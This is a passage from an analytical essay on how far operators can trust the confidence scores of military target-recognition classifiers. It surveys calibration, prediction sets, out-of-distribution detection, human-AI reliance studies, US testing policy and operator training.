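The confidence scores of neural networks are often too high, but engineers can correct them without retraining the network. They compare the network's scores with its accuracy on labelled examples it was not trained on, then fit a formula that brings the two into line. One common method, *temperature scaling*, divides all the raw class scores by a single number before the softmax. In the earlier example of the launcher picture, a divisor of 2 would lower the confidence score from 0.86 to 0.65. The label stays the same, because dividing by a positive number does not change the order of the classes.

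Another method, *isotonic regression*, replaces each score with the proportion of correct answers among held-out examples with similar scores, while never giving a higher raw score a lower corrected one.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) points out that these corrections assume new cases resemble the held-out ones. A correction can fail when the mix of cases changes, even if the classifier is as accurate as before on each kind of case. Suppose that, among tracks scored at 0.9, the classifier is right on all those with a clear signal and half of those with a cluttered one. If 80 of every 100 tracks with that score are clear in tests, it gets 90 right. In a theatre where only 20 are clear, it gets 60 right.

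Dong and colleagues prove that calibrated scores stay calibrated after a shift of this kind exactly when the cases that share a score have, on average, the same true chance of belonging to each class before and after the shift. In the example, this would hold if the new theatre had more clutter overall but the classifier gave the extra cluttered tracks suitably lower scores. They use the result to train classifiers on labelled examples from the old conditions and unlabelled ones from the new. This would suit an army that could record tracks in a new theatre but had not yet identified them.

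The proof covers only shifts in which a given input is still as likely to belong to each class as it was in the training data. An enemy who sends attack aircraft along an airliner's route at an airliner's speed breaks that condition, because the same track is now more likely to be hostile.

### Prediction sets

*Conformal prediction* gives the operator a *prediction set*, a list of labels that should include the right one in a chosen share of cases. To build sets with 90 percent coverage, engineers could proceed as follows:

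1. Take 99 labelled examples that the network did not train on. For each, subtract the network's score for the right label from 1, so that a larger result means a worse answer.
2. Sort the results from smallest to largest and find the 90th. Say it is 0.90.
3. For each new picture, list every label whose score is at least 0.10 (1 − 0.90).

The picture with scores of 0.86 for launcher, 0.12 for lorry and 0.03 for bus would get the set "launcher or lorry". The guarantee holds because, if the new picture comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so there is a 90 percent chance that it is no larger than the 90th. This works even with a poor network, though the sets will be larger.

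The argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the old and new cases could be shuffled together without changing any of the probabilities. The guarantee also applies only to average coverage. If 90 percent of tracks are familiar and their sets include the right label 95 percent of the time, the sets for the other 10 percent can include it just 45 percent of the time without breaking the guarantee.

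Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, and recent repairs all have drawbacks. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recalibrate the sets on unlabelled examples from the new conditions, using labels derived from the classifier's own predictions. On standard collections of handwritten digits and small photographs, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the sets larger. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that its method can keep the promised coverage under every shift in a class that engineers specify in advance, but an enemy has good reason to look for a shift outside that class.

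If engineers have labelled examples from the new conditions, they can make a classifier show more doubt on the harder cases. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tested this on simulated data in which 10 percent of the new cases had shifted and become harder to classify. Its methods produced longer lists of possible labels for the hard cases and greatly improved coverage, the share of lists that include the correct label, while keeping the lists for easy cases short. Retraining the model also improved coverage, but with few examples it made the lists too long and did not separate hard cases from easy ones. The experiment used between 200 and 5,000 examples for calibration, which an army would struggle to collect and label on the first night of a war.

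### Inputs the classifier has never seen

A prediction set can contain only labels the network was trained on, so it will never include a new type of vehicle. Engineers can add a separate detector that estimates how much an input differs from the training data. A simple version flags any picture whose highest score is low. More elaborate versions measure how far the network's internal representation of a picture is from those of its training pictures, or are trained on artificial examples of unusual inputs.

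*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes the last approach for self-driving cars. The researchers cut objects out of ordinary photographs and pasted them into street scenes at random sizes and positions to teach the detector to flag things that did not belong. They then tested it on animals, unusual vehicles, boxes and debris. In one test, they measured how many familiar pixels the detector flagged when it was set to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

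The false-alarm rate matters a great deal to an operator. Suppose a military detector catches 95 percent of unfamiliar vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar ones, and one vehicle in 100 is unfamiliar. Among 10,000 vehicles, it would raise 95 correct flags and 495 false ones. Only 16 percent of its warnings would be right, and operators might soon ignore them.

Tests on radar images of vehicles show that a network can easily assign a known label to something it has not learned to recognise. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks on synthetic aperture radar images of 40 types of civilian car, bus and truck. One network was 96.8 percent accurate on the scenes it had trained on, but only 22.8 percent accurate on new ones. Its accuracy on new scenes rose to 30.8 percent when the background was blanked out in both training and testing,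 so the background had been causing some of the errors.

Shaya then imitated a reference library with gaps by training the network on images of 30 vehicle types from two angles and ten other types from only one, and testing it at the angle missing for those ten. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network identified the ten types correctly 9 percent of the time and labelled 89.5 percent of their images as one of the 30 types it had been trained on at that angle. When none of the 40 types had training images at the test angle, accuracy was 22.4 percent, so filling most of the library made the network worse at recognising the vehicles still missing from it. Its accuracy on the other 30 types was about 69 percent, and a user who mostly saw those might not suspect a problem.

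Shaya concludes that when a vehicle is missing from the library, the classifier confidently misidentifies it instead of reporting low confidence or "unknown". The experiment does not quite show this, because it counted labels and did not report confidence scores. The scores for the missing vehicles may have been low. There is some reason to doubt this, because the Air Force model was right about 25 percent of the time from a new angle, with 90 percent confidence.

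Shaya's remedy is a hand-written rule that checks a learned classifier without relying on the network to detect a problem. The software has the angle at which the radar made each image, so it can find the nearest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The rule would miss a truck with new paint. It might also give analysts a lot of work, because even a 15-degree gap, the smallest Shaya could test, cut average accuracy to 57 percent. Networks tested at the single angle they had trained on scored between 83 and 89 percent.

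### When enemies are rare

Scores can also mislead when every object is familiar but enemies are rarer than they were in the tests. Suppose a classifier labels 95 percent of hostile tracks as hostile, along with 1 percent of friendly ones, and that there is one hostile track for every 4,000 friendly ones, roughly the ratio in the Patriot campaign of 2003. The share of "hostile" labels that are right is

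0.95 × 1 / (0.95 × 1 + 0.01 × 4,000) = 0.95 / 40.95 ≈ 2.3%

If half of the tracks in the test set were hostile, 99 percent of the same classifier's "hostile" labels on that set would be right. Engineers who calibrated its scores on that set would give a typical "hostile" label a score of about 0.99, and the crew would see that score even though the label had a 2 percent chance of being right in operation.

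Engineers can correct for this if they know how common enemies are. For a score s,

corrected odds = s / (1 − s) × (hostile-to-friendly ratio in the theatre / ratio in the test set)

In the balanced test set, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that a track is hostile. With one hostile track for every 4,000 friendly ones, the odds fall to about 0.025 to 1, or a 2.4 percent chance. During a heavy raid with one hostile track for every ten friendly ones, the same score for the same track would mean a 91 percent chance. The ratio of hostile to friendly tracks has to come from intelligence about the enemy, and it could change within an hour.

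In the quiet period, a label would need a score of about 0.9999 for the corrected chance of a real enemy to reach 71 percent. If that score were accurate, the classifier would be wrong only once in 10,000 such answers, so testers would need tens of thousands of test tracks with that score to confirm it.

Patriot's missile symbols had the same problem in 2003, but they did not come with a number that looked like the probability of a missile. A crew that sees "hostile, 0.99" may think the software has already accounted for how rare enemies are.

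### How people use confidence scores

The best support for the counterargument comes from an early experiment with a neural network. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, where the network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the others saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

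That last result is encouraging because the experts changed their approach in time. But the pilots had a second source of evidence because they could feel and see how the aircraft responded. A missile crew may learn that its response was wrong only after the missile has hit.

In 2009, the Canadian researchers Wang, Jamieson and Hollands gave 24 people a simulated aid for telling friendly soldiers from enemies and told half of them how reliable it was. Those who knew adjusted their decisions to its reliability more appropriately. In 2011, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson found that people relied on such an aid more appropriately when the display combined the target's identity and the aid's reliability in one symbol than when it showed them separately. These experiments support telling operators how reliable an aid is, but its reliability at a given setting is less specific than a confidence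 score for each target.

In later work at Canada's military research agency, soldiers aimed a modified rifle at simulated targets while an aid drew boxes around some of them. The aid detected friendly figures more readily than enemies. Hollands told Motherboard that participants who knew about this bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. They were clearly using the information, but that does not show they made fewer mistakes.

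Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether better use of confidence scores leads to better decisions. They asked 72 people to predict whether individual Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, first on their own and then with help from a model whose scores were well calibrated. Participants who saw the scores chose the model's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80 percent, while those who did not relied on it about equally at every confidence level.

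The scores therefore brought participants' trust closer to the model's accuracy in each case, but they did not make the final answers more accurate. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for participants. On their own, participants were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the model. They were less accurate than the model even when its confidence was low, so knowing when to doubt it helped them little.

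Operators might be better able to correct a classifier in target recognition. Geirhos and colleagues found that people and networks made largely unrelated errors on photographs, so an operator might do well on images that the classifier gets wrong. An operator could also add information that the classifier did not use, such as IFF or altitude data. An operator with only the same blurred picture might be no better placed than Zhang's participants.

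### When the scores are wrong

Zhang and colleagues' scores were accurate, but the scores a crew sees in a new theatre may not be. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people choose which of three cities a photograph showed. An AI gave them advice with a confidence score, and its advice was right 70 percent of the time in every group. The scores averaged 70 percent for one group, 60 percent for another and 80 percent for a third.

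In a study by Li and colleagues, only 26 percent of the people given an overconfident AI noticed that its confidence scores were too high. That group's misuse rate, a measure of mistaken reliance on wrong advice, was 41 percent, compared with 28 percent in the group given accurate scores. The AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its scores were accurate, but equally good advice with inflated scores raised it by only 7.2 points. Scores that were too low did about as much harm because they led people to reject good advice.

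Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 126 people, who learned during practice whether the scores were too high, too low or about right, and received feedback after each practice task and on the AI's overall performance. This time 74 percent of those with the overconfident AI noticed the problem, and they misused its advice less. But they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of its good advice, although the AI was as accurate as before. Their final results were no better than those of people who had received no help. Crews warned that a classifier's scores are too high in a new theatre could likewise ignore the classifier instead of mentally lowering its scores.

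The gap between confidence scores and accuracy was only 10 points in this experiment, compared with about 65 points for the Air Force model. People would probably notice a 65-point gap if they could find out which answers were wrong, but air-defence crews often cannot find out.

Other results are mixed. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) notes that showing confidence or explanations improved trust calibration in some earlier studies, made no difference in others and increased overreliance in yet others. The ship-steering experiment by Pharmer and colleagues was too small to be conclusive.

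Spillner and colleagues also tested one of the safeguards that had worked for Buçinca and colleagues, making people decide before they see the advice. Their 300 participants predicted whether university students would graduate, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong in four of 15 cases. Deciding first did not reduce acceptance of wrong advice. Participants never learned whether their answers were right, which makes the experiment more like work at a console than many others are, although predicting graduation is a very different task from interpreting radar tracks.

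### Showing evidence or showing answers

A confidence score can also determine which cases a person judges. The software keeps its high-confidence answers and sends the rest to a person. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, tested this with an AI that checked 1,918 factual sentences. The AI judged 87.7 percent of them correctly. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3 percent of the time. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

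The researchers then varied what people saw when they judged the doubtful sentences. Some saw only the web searches and quotations that the AI had collected. Others also saw some combination of its reasoning, verdict and confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) similarly took the 191 questions on which a small language model, GPT-5-mini, was least sure, and showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

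| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: searches and quotations only | Rose from 71.3% to 79.3% | 64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided; not significant |
| Jain and colleagues: the same, plus reasoning, verdict and confidence | Rose from 71.3% to about 84% | Fell significantly |
| Xu and colleagues: two likely answers with explanations | Rose by 17.4 points | Rose by 5.3 points; not significant |

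Evidence alone helped people when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did worse than they would have unaided. Showing only the verdict and score also had this harmful effect. The sentences all had low confidence scores, and participants who saw the score knew that the AI was unsure, but this did not stop them from following it. With evidence alone and a majority vote, people and AI together reached 91.3 percent accuracy.

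Xu and colleagues interpret their result as overreliance, but their figures show a lack of benefit more than harm. People who saw two wrong or partly wrong suggestions did no worse than unaided people. However, they tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right. A prediction set on a console could encourage the same habit if it always listed the classifier's top-ranked label first.

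Xu and colleagues gained much less by sending doubtful questions to people. Accuracy was 0.4 percentage points higher than with the AI alone, a difference too small for their experiment to detect. On the low-confidence questions used for testing, unaided people were right 28.4 percent of the time and the AI 37.7 percent, so there was little to gain from asking a person. The AI's confidence scores were also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, even after correction by isotonic regression on 40 percent of the data. On questions about deception, they were no better than chance. Correcting this model's scores could not add information they lacked, though a larger model might produce more informative scores.

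An air-defence system could use the same approach by sending low-scoring tracks to an operator who sees the speed, altitude, route and IFF reply but not the classifier's label. With no label to defer to, the operator would have to form an independent judgement. However, this method would miss errors in high-scoring labels, because those tracks never reach the operator. If the system accepted every label with a score above 0.80, a classifier that was wrong three quarters of the time at 90 percent confidence would send nothing for review. Routing by score therefore also needs a check on high-scoring labels, such as an operator reviewing a random sample of them.

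The best display may also change as operators gain experience. Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment after the same pool of people had practised, and unaided accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. On the doubtful sentences, the searches and quotations no longer helped, and the version with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate overall. A display that passed its trials with new operators could therefore do harm once they are experienced, even if the classifier has not changed.

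## Whether testing and training can show operators where a classifier fails

Confidence scores tend to be unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, where operators need them most. The counterargument therefore also depends on testers measuring where a classifier fails and instructors making sure crews have seen those failures before combat.

### What a test can establish

Suppose testers give a classifier 1,520 labelled pictures, most of them from a desert, and sort the results by condition.

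| Condition | Pictures | Share right | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, clear | 1,000 | 96% | 95–97% |
| Desert, dust | 300 | 85% | 81–89% |
| Forest | 200 | 75% | 69–80% |
| Snow | 20 | 55% | 34–74% |

The made-up classifier is right 91 percent of the time overall, but that figure would mislead a crew in a forest. The breakdown by condition is more useful because testers can use it to define an *envelope of use*, the conditions in which the classifier has proved accurate enough to rely on. A crew could learn to follow its labels in clear desert, check them in dust and forest, and treat it as untested in snow, where twenty pictures are too few to tell whether it is right a third of the time or three quarters of the time.

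Bansal's volunteers learned simple, consistent patterns of failure most easily. If a classifier fails in snow, operators can see when it is snowing. An envelope helps much less when the errors depend on something nobody has noticed, such as an accidental feature of the training pictures.

Knowing a system's operating envelope can also help people learn when not to intervene. The Navy's flight manual tells F/A-18 pilots to stay "out of the loop" during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, but to monitor the launch closely. Kahn (2025) explains in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than the pilot can, and that manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn argues that armed forces could become better than companies at managing such risks because they control how their people train and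 what procedures they follow.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system may not correspond directly to how well it performs in operations (CNAS, 2025). To measure automation bias, testers also have to put real crews at the console and count how many of the classifier's wrong labels they accept.

### How much a clean record proves

No classifier will get through a long test without ordinary mistakes. Testers may still hope to see none of the worst kind, such as an airliner labelled as an incoming missile. If the true rate of such failures is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

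(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and testers need roughly 47,000 trials to make the same claim.

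To rule out a rate of one false missile label per 10,000 friendly flights, testers would need almost three quarters as many flights as the coalition made in the 2003 campaign, all without a false label. Recorded and simulated tracks make testing on that scale feasible, but a simulator can only produce the problems its designers thought to include.

The bound also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. If 300 of the 30,000 flights took place near several Patriot radars, where ghost tracks could appear, the bound for that situation is 1 percent. Four kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three viewing angles, and vehicles with or without camouflage make 96 combinations, and testing each to the one-in-10,000 standard would take about 2.9 million trials. The Pentagon information sheet *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (CDAO, 2022) says that testing all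 operating conditions is impossible and calls for monitoring to continue after a system enters service.

Many trials are also less independent than they look. Suppose the 30,000 pictures are video frames from 300 drone flights, 100 from each. Frames of the same truck in the same light are nearly copies, so the classifier will tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong. If the correlation between frames from the same flight is just 0.1, the earlier formula for crews gives 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. Dividing 30,000 by 10.9 makes the test equivalent to about 2,750 independent trials, and the bound is roughly one in 900 instead of one in 10,000. If the frames from each flight always succeed or fail together, the bound is one in 100. A test with no failures cannot show which of these bounds is closer to the truth, because the correlation can't be estimated without failures.

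Random trials measure how often a classifier fails when nobody is looking for its failures. Those rates can be useless against an enemy who is looking for them, as the Russians who striped their trucks were. Americans for Responsible Innovation also warns of data poisoning, in which an adversary tampers with the training examples so that the network learns to misclassify certain objects. If the error appears only when a vehicle carries a particular mark, a test set without that mark will not reveal it.

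### After an update

Strictly speaking, a retrained classifier is a new one with no track record. Engineers can rerun the old test in minutes, which is an advantage over testing with live aircraft. But if they keep adjusting the network until it passes the same test, the result becomes a less reliable guide to how the network will perform on other pictures.

Some of the old evidence can carry over. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so

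new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of cases where the versions disagree

Engineers could run the old and new versions of a classifier on a million recorded tracks whose identities they do not know. If the versions disagree on 2,000, people can examine those instead of the full million. The method works well for small updates. It would save little work after the kind of overnight retraining that Maven needed in Ukraine, because that retraining was meant to change the classifier's answers.

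Crews also need to hear about the change. In December 2023, after US regulators had examined nearly a thousand crashes, Tesla recalled two million cars to add controls and alerts to Autosteer, part of its driver assistance software. The cars received the update over the air, and Kahn and colleagues describe how drivers got a written summary they could ignore, with no training or test. Regulators opened an investigation into the updated system four months later. An air-defence crew that received a retrained classifier in the same way would have an out-of-date idea of where it fails.

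### Testing written rules

Written rules can also allow more combinations of criteria than anyone can test. Twenty yes-or-no criteria give about a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly. Forty give about 1.1 trillion, which would take about 35 years to check at a thousand a second.

Engineers can often avoid this by reasoning about the rules. In the made-up points system used earlier, an aircraft in a safe-passage corridor cannot score below −35 on origin, zone and corridor, so those three criteria alone can never bring it to the hostile threshold of −50. Engineers can establish this for every such aircraft without running any trials. Mathematicians can also prove some things about a network, such as that no slight change to the pixels of a given picture will alter its label. But they cannot prove that the label is right, because nobody has a definition of "launcher" in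 pixels.

A classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time. Engineers can repeat its errors, but they have no short list of conditions from which to predict the next one. Americans for Responsible Innovation is therefore not quite right to distinguish older systems from neural networks by determinism, when it argues that older systems always give the same output for the same input and that neural networks are "not deterministic algorithms".

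Reasoning about rules can show that the software applies its criteria correctly, but not how often misleading cases will occur. Patriot's software followed its rules when it labelled the Tornado a missile. Testers would have had to sample real or realistic flights to learn how often a friendly aircraft would meet the same criteria, and the 3/n bound would have applied to them as well. The clock error of 1991 appeared only after a computer had run longer than specialists expected any crew to run it. Written rules make it easier to extend a test result to cases between those tested, but they give little protection against conditions that nobody included.

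### American testing policy in late 2026

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers both semi-autonomous and fully autonomous functions, so it can apply when a person still approves each target. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote in a letter that the directive's procedures are meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area, can be shut off and resist enemy manipulation (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

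NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI. Other documents fill part of that gap. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational tests are the most likely to expose automation bias because the kind of people who will use a weapon try it in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental tests, which take place earlier, while engineers are still building the system. A second guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) covers developmental tests of autonomous systems.

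Such methods are harder for the military to use than for a technology company. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) explains that many of the researchers' methods do not suit defence programmes, because one organisation builds the system and another tests it.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the first time the policy has had a fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews could help testing rules keep up with the technology. Gallego (2026) worried that a hurried rewrite would compress testing instead, and asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December,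 so the effect on testing is not yet known.

In June, the House Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would require the Pentagon to update the directive. A Senate panel approved more detailed provisions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that final passage of the new rules was uncertain.

### The test office after the 2025 cuts

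Testing rules need people to enforce them. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee the armed services' own tests, after scandals over weapons that had not been properly tested. The office also wrote the manual on testing AI. Less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced the office's civilian posts from 126 to 30.

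The size of the staff cut depends on which starting figure is used. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that only 106 of the 126 posts were filled. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees before the order, and 30 civilians and 15 service members afterwards. Hegseth said the office had redundant functions and that the change would save $300 million a year.

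The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173. Some of the programmes removed had ended or merged, and officials decided that others no longer needed oversight. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left the testing office less able to oversee even the remaining programmes. Staff told the auditors that they each had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know well, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings (GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026).

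These judgements come from people whose colleagues had lost their jobs, and the audit did not identify a faulty classifier that testing had missed. The services still run their own tests, and former officials told Defense One that the cuts might not affect safety. But fewer specialists now check whether a test covered the right conditions, and a clean test record is most likely to mislead when it did not.

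Programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route, get less central scrutiny. In February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes were on the office's oversight list, according to a letter from members of the Senate and House armed services committees (U.S. Senate, 2026). The legislators also complained that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. They argued that the Pentagon was not meeting the fiscal 2026 defence act's requirement to request enough money for the office to do its job.

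Demand for testing is likely to grow. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The same memo calls for guidance to the services on career fields in robotics. That could help with the lack of console experience Hawley saw in Patriot crews, if people stay in those careers long enough to learn their systems.

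### Certification before a contract

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed doing much of this work earlier. Congress would require an AI system to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awarded a contract. Each system would come with a defence model card, a document describing its training data and their known gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated it, the conditions in which they expected it to perform worse, and its known failures. The card would also list uses for which the system was not certified.

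This would give crews and commanders a written statement of the conditions in which the classifier can be used. Government testers would also no longer depend on a separate company's willingness to tell them what the network had been trained on. An entry such as "not validated in snow" might have helped the Americans who took Maven to Ukraine.

A certificate issued before the contract will go out of date, however, as engineers retrain the classifier and the enemy changes its equipment. It would have to apply to a particular version of the classifier and expire when that version changed substantially. It could also increase overtrust. The West Point cadets followed a well-tested adviser more readily although it was no more accurate than one still in testing, and a crew might likewise trust a classifier more because it had an old certificate.

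The proposal would also give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system makes a lethal attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to form a basic picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. Commanders could get waivers, and the rule would exclude defensive systems that cannot wait, which might well include missile defence. In any case, the crew that shot down the Tornado had far longer than five seconds and still had very little evidence against the label.

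### Learning from an aid's mistakes

Governments have already endorsed training as a remedy. The non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to train personnel to understand the limits of military AI and reduce the risk of automation bias. A UN group of government experts has been negotiating over autonomous weapons in Geneva, and Kahn noted in November 2025 that its draft, known as the rolling text, also refers to automation bias.

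A lecture on the aid's limits is the easiest training to provide. Wickens gives the example of telling drivers that a car's sensor cannot detect low-contrast objects in poor visibility. He also recommends letting trainees experience a failure, which he calls inoculation, so that they have seen one before the aid fails in service.

*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports the classic experiment on this question. Participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while others only heard that it could be wrong. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked more of the relevant information before accepting a diagnosis, but still not everything they needed to. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, some participants followed it, and they tended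 to be the ones who had checked least.

Experience therefore worked better than a warning but did not remove the problem. This was a small laboratory study. Its participants could also inspect the machine whose faults the aid diagnosed, and training cannot make an operator check evidence that the console does not show.

Later experiments by Manzey and other colleagues found that some people who followed a wrong diagnosis had already looked at the readings that contradicted it, which is the strong form of automation bias described earlier. Such people may need practice in deciding what a contradictory reading means and how much contradictory evidence is enough to outweigh the aid's diagnosis.

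The benefits may also wear off. Wickens cites Hertwig and Erev for the claim that learning from experience is more robust than learning from a description. But their work on decisions also shows that people who learn the odds from experience tend to underweight rare events. An operator who saw five failures in a week of training and none in the following year may come to act as if failures never happen.

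### Planting errors in ordinary work

Continuing to stage failures can keep operators' experience of them fresh. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and then shows screeners whether they spotted the weapons. An armed force could insert wrong labels into recorded tracks during regular simulator sessions. Doing this on a live air-defence console would be dangerous because a crew might fire at a fake missile or dismiss a real one as a drill.

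With an aid that errs once in 1,000 uses, most operators will see no error in 500 uses. If instructors also plant a wrong label in one track in every 100, more than 99 percent of operators will see at least one in 500 tracks. Planted and natural errors together would be about 11 times as common as natural errors alone, which should also weaken the prevalence effect, at least during the sessions.

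Because instructors know which labels are wrong, planted errors would also let them measure how often each operator accepts wrong advice. The 3/n bound limits this measurement too. An operator who rejects all ten planted errors might still accept up to a quarter of them in the long run. To show a rate below 5 percent, the operator would have to reject about 60 in a row. A force could check a whole battalion this way quite quickly, but would need months to learn much about one person.

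Too many planted errors could make crews distrust correct labels. In experiments by Li and colleagues, people who learned that an AI's confidence scores were inflated then rejected more of its good advice. Crews who see wrong labels on one in ten simulated tracks may be similarly suspicious of a classifier that errs once in a thousand. Instructors would need to tell them how often real errors occur, and penalize them for rejecting correct labels as well as for accepting wrong ones.

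### Failures that nobody rehearsed

A trainee who sees a classifier fail in snow could learn only that it fails in snow, or that it can also fail in other conditions. The first lesson helps the crew decide when to check labels, but it could make matters worse when the next failure is different. A crew that has learned to check labels in snow and trust them in the desert will be least prepared when the classifier mislabels a striped truck in the desert. The second lesson covers both cases, but the crew has to spend time checking labels that are nearly all correct.

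In *Experience of automation failures in training* (2016), Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell trained participants to run a simulated process-control system with an automatic repair function. During training, the function worked perfectly for one group, missed faults for another, and misdiagnosed them for a third. A week later, all three groups faced both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, so practice with one kind of failure had not prepared them for the other. The differences in trust that the groups had acquired in training also disappeared during the later session.

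That result is evidence against the idea that seeing any failure makes people generally careful. It seems to conflict with the Sandia result that a general warning helped people catch both kinds of error. But the Sandia participants read the warning just before they started, so its effect had no time to fade.

Varied practice might work better than repeating known failures. Instructors could stage misses, plausible wrong labels, high scores on unfamiliar vehicles and false tracks, so that crews learn to check what independent evidence they have instead of memorising a list of faults. To test whether this works, researchers would have to leave some kinds of failure out of the training. One group of crews might practise with snow, dust and jamming while another spends the same time on ordinary tracks. Both would then face painted vehicles, which neither had seen in training. If the first group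 accepted fewer wrong labels without rejecting more correct ones, the practice would have prepared it for a new kind of failure.

Even that would leave out the failures that a crew has no means of detecting, however sceptical its training has made it.
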